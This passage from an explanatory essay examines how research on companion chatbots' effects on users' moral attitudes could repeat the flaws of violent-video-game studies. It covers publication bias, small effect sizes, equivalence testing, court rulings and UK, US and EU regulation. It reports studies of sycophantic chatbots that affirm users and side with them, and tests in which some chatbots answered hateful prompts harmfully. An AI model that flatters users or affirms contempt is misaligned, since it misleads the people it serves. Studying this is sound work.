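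These are good reasons to distrust the higher figures, but the comparison also has problems. The analysis of the ten best samples was exploratory, and one of the people scoring the studies had argued one side of the dispute for years. Samples with better measures may also have differed in other ways. For example, most of the Latino participants came from a single Texas city and answered a well-validated questionnaire. A questionnaire validated for spotting children with clinical problems could also miss a small rise in shoving among children without them.

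The two sides also disagreed about what the result meant. A correlation of 0.06 that remains after adjustment could be a small effect of games or the result of a confounder nobody adjusted for. Pooling more studies with the same weakness makes the estimate more precise but doesn't show which explanation is right. The same problem continues in the 2026 exchange between Lacko and colleagues and their critics over the Czech panel.

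Finally, they disagreed about the threshold. Drummond and colleagues decided in advance to treat correlations below 0.10 as not supporting the hypothesis, and mention that one reviewer wanted a threshold of about 0.04 and another about 0.2. They defended 0.10 partly by arguing that flawed methods can produce anything smaller. That argument is about study quality, so a better study could overcome it. No meta-analysis, however, can determine whether a genuine effect of 0.06 would be worth worrying about.

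### How chatbot research could repeat this

Four of the carry-over experiments described earlier would form an asymmetric funnel plot, because the smaller studies found larger effects. The study in which people shamed ChatGPT had about 38 people per group and found d = 0.8. The dancing robot study had 195 people in total and found d = 0.38. The two caption studies had 1,261 people between them and found d of about 0.24. A PET line fitted to these results would put the effect in a very large study close to zero.

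That line is unreliable because the three papers used different treatments and measured different things. Following an instruction to scold a chatbot may well affect people more than watching a robot dance does. With so few comparable studies, no correction can distinguish publication bias from a real difference between experiments. Reviewers of chatbot research will have this problem for some time, and should report a range of corrected estimates rather than choose one.

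Measuring many outcomes can also lead to exaggerated effects. If a chatbot has no effect, and a team with 50 people per group measures ten unrelated outcomes and reports only the largest difference, that difference will average d = 0.31. Reporting every outcome reduces this danger. Kühn and colleagues ran 208 tests in their two-month trial of Grand Theft Auto. Only 3 were significant in the direction of harm, while chance alone should produce about 10 significant results in one direction or the other. If they had published only those 3, the trial would have looked like evidence that violent games are harmful.

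Companies could distort the record in the opposite direction, since they have reasons to prefer results that show no harm. Some of the largest chatbot studies depended on AI companies. OpenAI staff worked on the four-week ChatGPT trial, and Anthropic analysed its own users' conversations. Their involvement doesn't show that either study was biased, and outsiders could not have analysed those conversations without Anthropic. But if a company withholds an unwelcome study, outsiders may not know it exists.

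Suppose the true effect is d = 0.1 and only studies without a significant harmful result are published. With 50 people per group, the published average would be 0.07, so the filter would do little damage. With 2,000 per group, the average would be 0.05, and 89% of the studies would be missing. Suppressing unwelcome results therefore most distorts the evidence from large studies, which are the most informative and which companies are best placed to run. If a pool mixed small, alarming studies from universities with large, reassuring ones from companies, its funnel plot would show the usual gap left by publication bias, even though large, alarming studies were missing as well as small, reassuring ones.

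To reduce this risk, researchers should secure the right to publish before anyone sees the results. Companies could also register every study they approve, including those they later stop. If privacy prevents them from sharing conversations, an outside team could write the analysis code in advance and have the company run it, while an auditor checks that the data are complete. Studies funded by campaign groups need the same precautions, because those groups may prefer alarming results.

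Journalists also favour alarming findings. A finding that AI girlfriends make men despise women would make international headlines, while a null result would probably get none. Early studies also shape what later teams expect to find. The APA's experience suggests that a statement's qualifications can get lost in public debate, so a university announcing a chatbot study should say in the headline what the researchers measured. For example, if they measured harsher ratings of a joke caption, the headline shouldn't use the word "cruelty".

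### Making future studies easier to pool

Registered reports are designed to prevent publication bias. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis to a journal before collecting data or, if the data already exist, before analysing them. If reviewers approve, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the result, so a null finding is as likely to be published as a dramatic one. Reviewers can also improve the design while it can still be changed.

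Registered reports don't settle disputes about what to measure or adjust for. *Violent video game engagement is not associated with adolescents' aggressive behaviour* was a registered report, yet critics later reanalysed its data with a different measure of exposure and reached a different conclusion. They could not, however, claim that the original analysis had been chosen to suit the result. Preregistered studies of violent games have mostly found no link with aggression, but only two of the 28 longitudinal samples in the 2020 meta-analysis were preregistered.

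In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together. They agree in advance on the measure, the comparison and what each possible result would imply, and ideally a neutral person runs the analysis. After the 2017 dispute, Hilgard began planning a joint replication with Douglas Gentile of Iowa State University, and said that if they found an effect, he would have "a lot of crow to eat".

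Two teams studying sycophancy are well suited to a joint study. Cheng and colleagues found that affirmation made people surer that they were in the right, while Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary sycophantic chatbot brought people's decisions closer together. They used different tasks and comparison groups, so both could be correct. A joint study could have people discuss real conflicts with an affirming, neutral or critical chatbot, or with no chatbot, and measure the outcomes for both sides of each conflict. Each team would first have to write down which result would change its mind. The collaboration would fail if the teams could agree only on a compromise that neither considered a fair test.

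Multi-laboratory replication addresses the problem of small samples by having many teams run the same protocol and promise to report every result. Thirty-two laboratories with 50 people per group would together have about 1,600 per group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting d = 0.1. In the first example, the published studies of this size averaged 0.48, but with every result reported, the average would be close to 0.1. The spread between laboratories would also show whether the effect varies by country or language. For chatbots, every laboratory would need to use the same frozen model version and system prompt, since a company's update halfway through could otherwise look like a difference between countries.

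Shared outcome measures would help even teams that never work together. Chatbot researchers have so far measured hostility in emails, ratings of captions, cooperation, punishment and willingness to apologise, and an average of these would be hard to interpret. If every team added the same dozen moral scenarios and the same questions about what others approve of, reviewers could pool results from the same measures, and nobody could pick the scale with the best result. Before agreeing on a set, researchers should check that it detects changes known to be real, for instance by giving it to people before and after a course on workplace harassment. If the shared scenarios were insensitive, every study would miss the same effect, and the null results would look more convincing as they accumulated.

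## How large a shift would matter, and what courts and regulators ask

Suppose future studies consistently find that people who spend a year with a companion chatbot end up more tolerant of contempt for women, by d = 0.1. That is 2 points on the 100-point scale, or a correlation of r = 0.05, close to the pooled long-term figures for violent games. Some psychologists would say an effect this small shows nothing, while others would point out that millions of people use these chatbots.

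### Why some researchers dismiss correlations near 0.05

In large surveys, almost everything correlates slightly with everything else. The psychologist Paul Meehl called this the crud factor. He and David Lykken compared 15 variables, such as family background and leisure activities, among about 57,000 Minnesota school students, and found a statistically significant relationship in all 105 pairs. In a sample that large, any correlation above about 0.008 is significant.

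In 2021, Christopher Ferguson and Moritz Heene tried to estimate how large these background correlations are in aggression research. They took 29 variables with little theoretical connection to aggression and correlated them with delinquency or conduct problems in two large surveys. Some of the correlations approached or exceeded 0.10, so they recommended that researchers not treat correlations below 0.10 as support for a hypothesis.

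Measurement problems can produce correlations of the same size. Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson mention several in *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play*, including teenagers giving joke answers. If 1 respondent in 100 answers 2.5 standard deviations above everyone else's average on both chatbot use and contempt, those answers alone create a correlation of about 0.06. Drummond and colleagues also note that pooled estimates for violent games have fallen from 0.15 in early work to their own 0.059.

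But a researcher can't dismiss a result as crud without knowing how much crud to expect. Amy Orben and Daniël Lakens make this point in *Crud (Re)Defined*, where they found that researchers often use the concept to discount tiny effects but that few understand it well. A chatbot study could estimate the background level by extending the negative-control method to, say, 50 attitudes that never came up in the chats. If half of those correlated with use at 0.05 or more, a correlation of 0.05 between use and contempt would be unremarkable.

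The crud factor, the background correlation between variables, is also a problem for surveys but not for randomised trials. Demand effects and uneven dropout could still produce a spurious d = 0.1 in a trial.

### Why others take them seriously

Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, object to the common practice of squaring correlations, which can make effects look negligible. For example, a correlation of 0.05 explains only 0.25% of the variation in an outcome. They consider such an effect very small for explaining a single event but potentially consequential "in the not-very-long run", if researchers have estimated it reliably.

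In a classic example from baseball, Robert Abelson calculated in 1985 that a batter's skill explains about a third of 1% of the variation in whether he gets a hit on a single turn at bat. Over a season, skill matters a great deal because luck largely averages out.

A similar calculation works for conduct at work. Suppose that using a companion correlates at r with how disrespectfully a man behaves in one meeting, and that his behaviour in any two meetings correlates at ρ. The correlation with his average behaviour over k meetings is:

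r over k meetings = r × √k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

If r is 0.05 and the companion is the only thing that makes some men consistently ruder than others, ρ is 0.05² = 0.0025 and the correlation over 100 meetings is 0.45. But some men are consistently ruder for many other reasons. If ρ is 0.3, the correlation over 100 meetings is 0.09, and adding more meetings will barely raise it. How much a small effect accumulates therefore depends on how much people differ for other reasons, which researchers have to measure.

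The argument also fits repeated behavior better than attitudes. If a questionnaire shows r = 0.05 after a year with a companion chatbot, that figure already includes any effect that accumulated over the year. The effect may keep growing, but multiplying it by 365 evenings would count the same exposure twice.

Farid Anvari and colleagues warn in *Not All Effects Are Indispensable* that psychologists may now accept every small effect as important because it could accumulate or apply to many people. Anyone who reasons this way has to consider what could counteract an effect as well as what could amplify it. In the paper's preprint, Anvari and colleagues examined 48 citations of one recent defence of small effects. Of these, 31 used the defence to justify the importance of a finding, and none of the citing articles considered any counterargument.

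There is poor evidence that the effects of violent games accumulate. Effects were slightly smaller when surveys were further apart. Drummond and colleagues suggest that there may be a real effect that fades, or no real effect and some measurement problem that matters less over longer periods. They favour the second explanation. Someone who claims that a companion's effect accumulates should predict its size after three, six and twelve months of use, so that a study can prove the prediction wrong.

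Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele argued in the games dispute that a small effect can matter when many people are exposed to it. This argument doesn't require the effect to accumulate, but the effect must be real. If a correlation of 0.05 is spurious, it isn't evidence of a shift, even if ten million people use the product.

### The dispute over teenagers and screens

Research on screen use shows how the same kind of data can look trivial or alarming. In *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019), Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 355,000 British and American adolescents. They ran thousands of defensible analyses, varying the questions and adjustments, and examined the whole range of results. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.06. Regularly eating potatoes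 was almost as negatively associated with well-being as technology use was, and wearing glasses was more negatively associated with it.

Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues replied in *Underestimating Digital Media Harm* (2020). They argued that Orben and Przybylski had combined activities as different as watching television and using social media, and that this hid a stronger association between social media and poor well-being among girls. They also argued that the percentage of variation explained is a poor guide to practical importance. Twenge and Keith Campbell had earlier reported that heavy users of digital media were 48% to 171% more likely than light users to be unhappy, low in well-being or at risk of suicide.

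Part of the contrast comes from presentation. Suppose 10% of teenagers are depressed, and depression correlates with screen use at 0.06. Then 12.3% of those whose use is two standard deviations above average will be depressed, compared with 9.0% of those one standard deviation below. That is 37% more, which sounds worse than "0.4% of the variation", though both describe the same correlation. The critics report larger percentages, which require a stronger association among the heaviest users than this straight-line calculation allows. Neither presentation shows whether screens caused the depression.

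The criticism about combining activities applies to chatbots. *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (Children of the Digital Age, 2026) cites a survey by Ofcom, the British communications regulator, which found that 53% of child chatbot users used them for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to. If the users seeking company shifted by d = 0.2 and nobody else changed, the average shift among all child users would be 0.018. A study that measured only overall chatbot use would almost certainly miss it.

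### What a small average shift does at the extreme

Harmful conduct may come mainly from people with extreme views, and a small change in the average can increase their number. Suppose 2% of ten million users hold an extreme view, such as that women deserve contempt, and that scores for this attitude follow a normal distribution. The threshold for the extreme view is then 2.05 standard deviations above the average. If everyone shifts up by 0.1 standard deviations, the share above the threshold rises to about 2.5%, adding roughly 54,000 people. A shift down of the same size would leave about 44,000 fewer people above the threshold than at the start.

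The 54,000 people who crossed the threshold all started within 2 points of it, so the companion hasn't turned moderates into extremists. The calculation matters only if conduct worsens as scores rise in that range. It also relies on the bell curve being accurate far from the average, where surveys have few respondents.

The answer changes much more if only some users' norms shift. In the table, the average shift is 0.1 standard deviations in the first four rows and 0.01 in the last two.

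| Who becomes more tolerant | Share with the extreme view | Extra people in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by 0.1 standard deviations | 2.5% | 54,000 |
| A random 10%, by 1 standard deviation | 3.3% | 126,000 |
| The 10% who were already most tolerant, by 1 | 10.0% | 800,000 |
| The 10% who were least tolerant, by 1 | 2.0% | none |
| A random 1%, by 1 | 2.1% | 13,000 |
| The 1% just below the threshold, by 1 | 3.0% | 100,000 |

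The same average can therefore be consistent with anywhere from zero to 800,000 new extremists. The last row is the most worrying for research, because a shift confined to 1% of users would barely change the average but still produce more extremists than a shift of 0.1 in all users.

Trials should therefore report the share of people in each group who end up above a threshold chosen in advance, as well as the average. But detecting a rise in that share from 2% to 2.5% would take about 12,000 people per group, nearly eight times as many as detecting the average shift that would produce it. If researchers have good reason to think they know who is vulnerable, recruiting those people is more practical, with the precautions discussed earlier.

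### When a null result counts as evidence

To tell a real absence of effect from a study too small to detect one, researchers need to decide beforehand on the smallest effect that would matter for the decision at hand, called the smallest effect of interest. They can then use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out effects of that size or larger.

The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests. If the smallest effect of interest is d = 0.1 in either direction, one test checks whether the effect is below 0.1 and the other whether it is above −0.1. A trial passes both at the 5% level exactly when its 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.1 and 0.1. The table shows how this works for four invented trials.

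| People per group | Observed d | 90% confidence interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.02 | −0.14 to 0.18 | Inconclusive |
| 1,570 | 0.02 | −0.04 to 0.08 | Any effect is too small to matter |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.07 | There is an effect, but it is too small to matter |
| 1,570 | 0.20 | 0.14 to 0.26 | There is an effect, and it is large enough to matter |

The first two trials found the same non-significant difference, but only the larger one is evidence that the companion is safe in this respect. If the true effect were zero, a trial would need about 1,710 people per group for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within these limits.

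In the three-week sycophancy trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the difference in intellectual humility was d = 0.01, with a 90% interval of roughly −0.12 to 0.14. That result would pass an equivalence test with limits of ±0.15 but fail one with limits of ±0.1. A researcher who set the limits after seeing the result could therefore choose whether it passed.

The limit is hard to justify. Drummond and colleagues list several possible grounds, including theory, earlier findings, conventional labels and the resources that society might waste on an effect without tangible results. A convention such as r = 0.10 is public and hard to manipulate, but it does not measure harm. A regulator could instead base the limit on harm, for example by deciding that 10,000 more people with extreme views among ten million users would justify action. If everyone shifted equally, that would correspond to d = 0.02,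 and a trial would need nearly 40,000 people per group to detect it. Regulators may therefore care about effects that are too small for trials to realistically detect, and they should say so rather than treat an inconclusive trial as reassurance.

### Small correlations that lasted five decades

Better estimates don't always settle what a small effect means. Since the 1970s, researchers following George Gerbner have studied cultivation, the idea that heavy viewers gradually come to see the world as television shows it. For example, people who watch a lot of crime drama might overestimate their own risk of violence. In *Television, Continuity, and Change* (2021), Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan pooled 3,842 results from 406 samples collected over five decades. The average correlation was 0.107 and had stayed fairly stable.

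Chance can't explain a correlation that persistent, but selection can. In 1979, Anthony Doob and Glenn Macdonald surveyed people in Toronto and found that the overall link between watching television and fear of crime largely disappeared once they accounted for neighbourhood crime rates. People in dangerous areas watched more television and had more to fear. The correlation will persist for fifty years if that pattern does.

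Paul Hirsch also reanalysed American survey data used to support the theory and found that little of the association remained after adjusting for several differences between viewers at once. Gerbner and colleagues replied that television affects some groups differently from others. They proposed that heavy viewing makes the views of different groups more alike, which they called mainstreaming, so an effect can exist within groups but be hard to see overall. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to disprove unless researchers predict which groups will move.

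Mainstreaming also depends on everyone seeing similar programmes. A chatbot that affirms each user's existing opinions should push them apart instead.

### The US Supreme Court and violent games

Judges have already had to decide whether small media effects justify a law. In 2005, California banned the sale or rental of certain violent video games to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $1,000. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck the law down by seven votes to two.

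Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, held that games are protected speech. California therefore had to meet strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, by identifying an actual problem and showing that restricting speech was necessary to solve it. The state admitted it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors, but argued that the legislature could rely on a reasonable prediction. Scalia answered that because the state bore the risk of uncertainty, "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

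Scalia's opinion found the research inadequate for several reasons:

- Most of it showed correlation rather than cause, and many of the studies had methodological flaws that their authors admitted.
- At best, it linked games to "minuscule real-world effects", such as making louder noises for a few minutes after playing. This was a reference to the noise-blast task.
- Craig Anderson, whose research California relied on, had acknowledged that the effects were about as large as those of violence on television, and that cartoons and even pictures of guns could have similar effects. California had left all of those alone.

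The criticism that the studies showed only correlation was too sweeping, since many of them were randomised experiments. The objection to the outcomes they measured was stronger, and it would also apply to many of the carry-over experiments with chatbots.

In dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer accepted the same demanding test but thought California had met it. He cited experiments, longitudinal studies, meta-analyses and statements by professional associations, and appended long lists of research on both sides. He acknowledged that he lacked the expertise to say who was right, so he would have deferred to the elected legislature. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented on different grounds, arguing that the Constitution doesn't protect speech to minors that bypasses their parents. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed that the law was invalid, but because it was too vague.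 He warned against assuming that interactive games affect players no differently from books.

Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association turned partly on which side should lose when the evidence is uncertain. Justices Scalia and Breyer considered the same conflicting studies, and their disagreement about how far to defer to the legislature mattered at least as much as any disagreement about effect sizes. The Court did not find that violent video games are harmless.

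It isn't yet clear how far the decision protects chatbots. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech. Even if the courts do protect such output, a law requiring chatbots to tell users that they are talking to a machine would be easier to defend than one requiring companions to object to sexist remarks, because the second would dictate which opinions a product must express.

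### What Ofcom and current laws focus on

In November 2026, Britain's Ofcom published *Artificial Intimacy*, a discussion paper on how people use AI companions and what this could mean for online safety. The paper considers risks beyond individual harmful messages, according to Children of the Digital Age, an organisation that teaches online safety. The organisation gives the example of a child who keeps asking a chatbot to settle arguments with friends. No single reply breaks a rule, but the child may start relying on the chatbot instead of talking to the friends. The organisation adds that researchers still need to establish how often such patterns occur and what they lead to.

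Ofcom's survey, published the same day, covered 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents. It found that 81% of the children who were online had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that 35% of child users used one daily. These figures show how many children could be affected, but not whether their moral attitudes have changed.

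Tests of chatbots' replies bear more directly on attitudes. Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026) describes research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism. Its researchers held 180 test conversations with ten systems and assessed 1,800 replies to antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. About one in thirty replies from mainstream chatbots received a high-risk rating. Among the mainstream systems, dedicated companions did worse than general assistants, and replies became more likely to be harmful as conversations went on. No real users took part, so the tests show how chatbots might reply to a hostile user, but not whether those replies change anyone's attitudes.

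British law mostly covers what chatbots produce and how people can access it. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation what you need to know* explains that the Online Safety Act doesn't cover a chatbot if users can interact only with the chatbot itself, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. A companion chatbot that affirms contempt for women for a year could meet all three conditions. Only the government and Parliament can change the Act's scope. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) reports that Ofcom opened an investigation into the companion company Novi in January 2026 over whether it had adequate age checks for pornography.

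American states have passed laws specifically for companion chatbots, but these also address other harms, and legislators could justify them without any evidence about moral norms. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that the companion is not human. California's, in force since January 2026, has similar rules on disclosure and suicide. For users known to be minors, it also requires break reminders and measures to stop companions from showing them sexually explicit images. It lets people injured by a violation sue for the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

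The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulative systems, but only if they materially distort people's behaviour in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* argues that the Act fits companion chatbots poorly because their harms develop over time within a relationship, and the relationship can make users vulnerable. It calls for a dedicated theory of harm. Such a theory would help researchers decide what to measure, but they would still need a counterfactual.

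### Proof for a warning, a design duty, damages and a ban

The more a measure would cost if the feared effect does not exist, the more proof it needs. In the simplest calculation, a measure that costs C and would prevent harm worth H is worth taking if the probability that the effect is real exceeds C/H. If preventing the harm would be worth £100 million, a £2 million measure is worth taking if that probability is above 2%, while one that costs users and companies £60 million is worth taking only if it is above 60%. Legal rights complicate this calculation, but it explains why the same evidence can justify one measure and not another.

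A warning imposes little burden, so it mainly needs to be true. The experiments by Cheng and colleagues already support telling users that chatbots often side with them when other people would not, but they don't support a label saying that companion chatbots make people sexist. A warning that overstates the danger could also put off people who benefit, like the participant who turned to a chatbot because some people in the LGBTQ community were unsupportive.

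Imposing a design duty requires evidence that a product behaves badly and that a feasible change would help. The relevant comparison is with a better-designed companion, so regulators don't need to know how users would have fared without one. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's tests could justify requiring companies to test long conversations as well as single replies. To justify requiring companies to make companions challenge users more, regulators would need a trial showing that this reduces contempt and doesn't merely drive hostile users to another app.

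Damages depend on what happened to a particular person. In an ordinary civil case, a claimant must usually show that the product more likely than not caused the harm. When the only evidence is statistical, lawyers sometimes use this formula:

probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

The relative risk (RR) is how many times as common the harm is among users as it would be without the product. If everyone shifts by 0.1 standard deviations, the share with an extreme view rises from 2% to 2.54%, so RR is 1.27 and the probability of causation is 21%. A court could accept that the companion had produced 54,000 extra people with extreme views and still find that any particular user with such a view would probably have held it anyway. The probability of causation passes 50% only if the risk more than doubles, as in the third row of the earlier table, where the probability is 80%.

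Evidence about the individual can make a case much stronger than the statistics alone suggest. In the invented case, this could be a record of the man publicly defending his female colleagues until he got the companion, together with chat logs showing his contempt growing after it encouraged him. A gradual change with no earlier record of his views would be hard to prove either way.

A ban needs the strongest evidence because it removes the benefits along with the harms. Its supporters would need a comparison with no companion at all, which most of the sycophancy experiments lack, and reasons to think that a warning or a redesign would not be enough. In the United States, if courts treat chatbot output as speech, *Brown* suggests that a ban meant to protect users' attitudes would fail on the current evidence. A ban for minors might have a better chance if it were based on self-harm or sexual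 content, and the government would then not need to show that anyone's moral norms had shifted.
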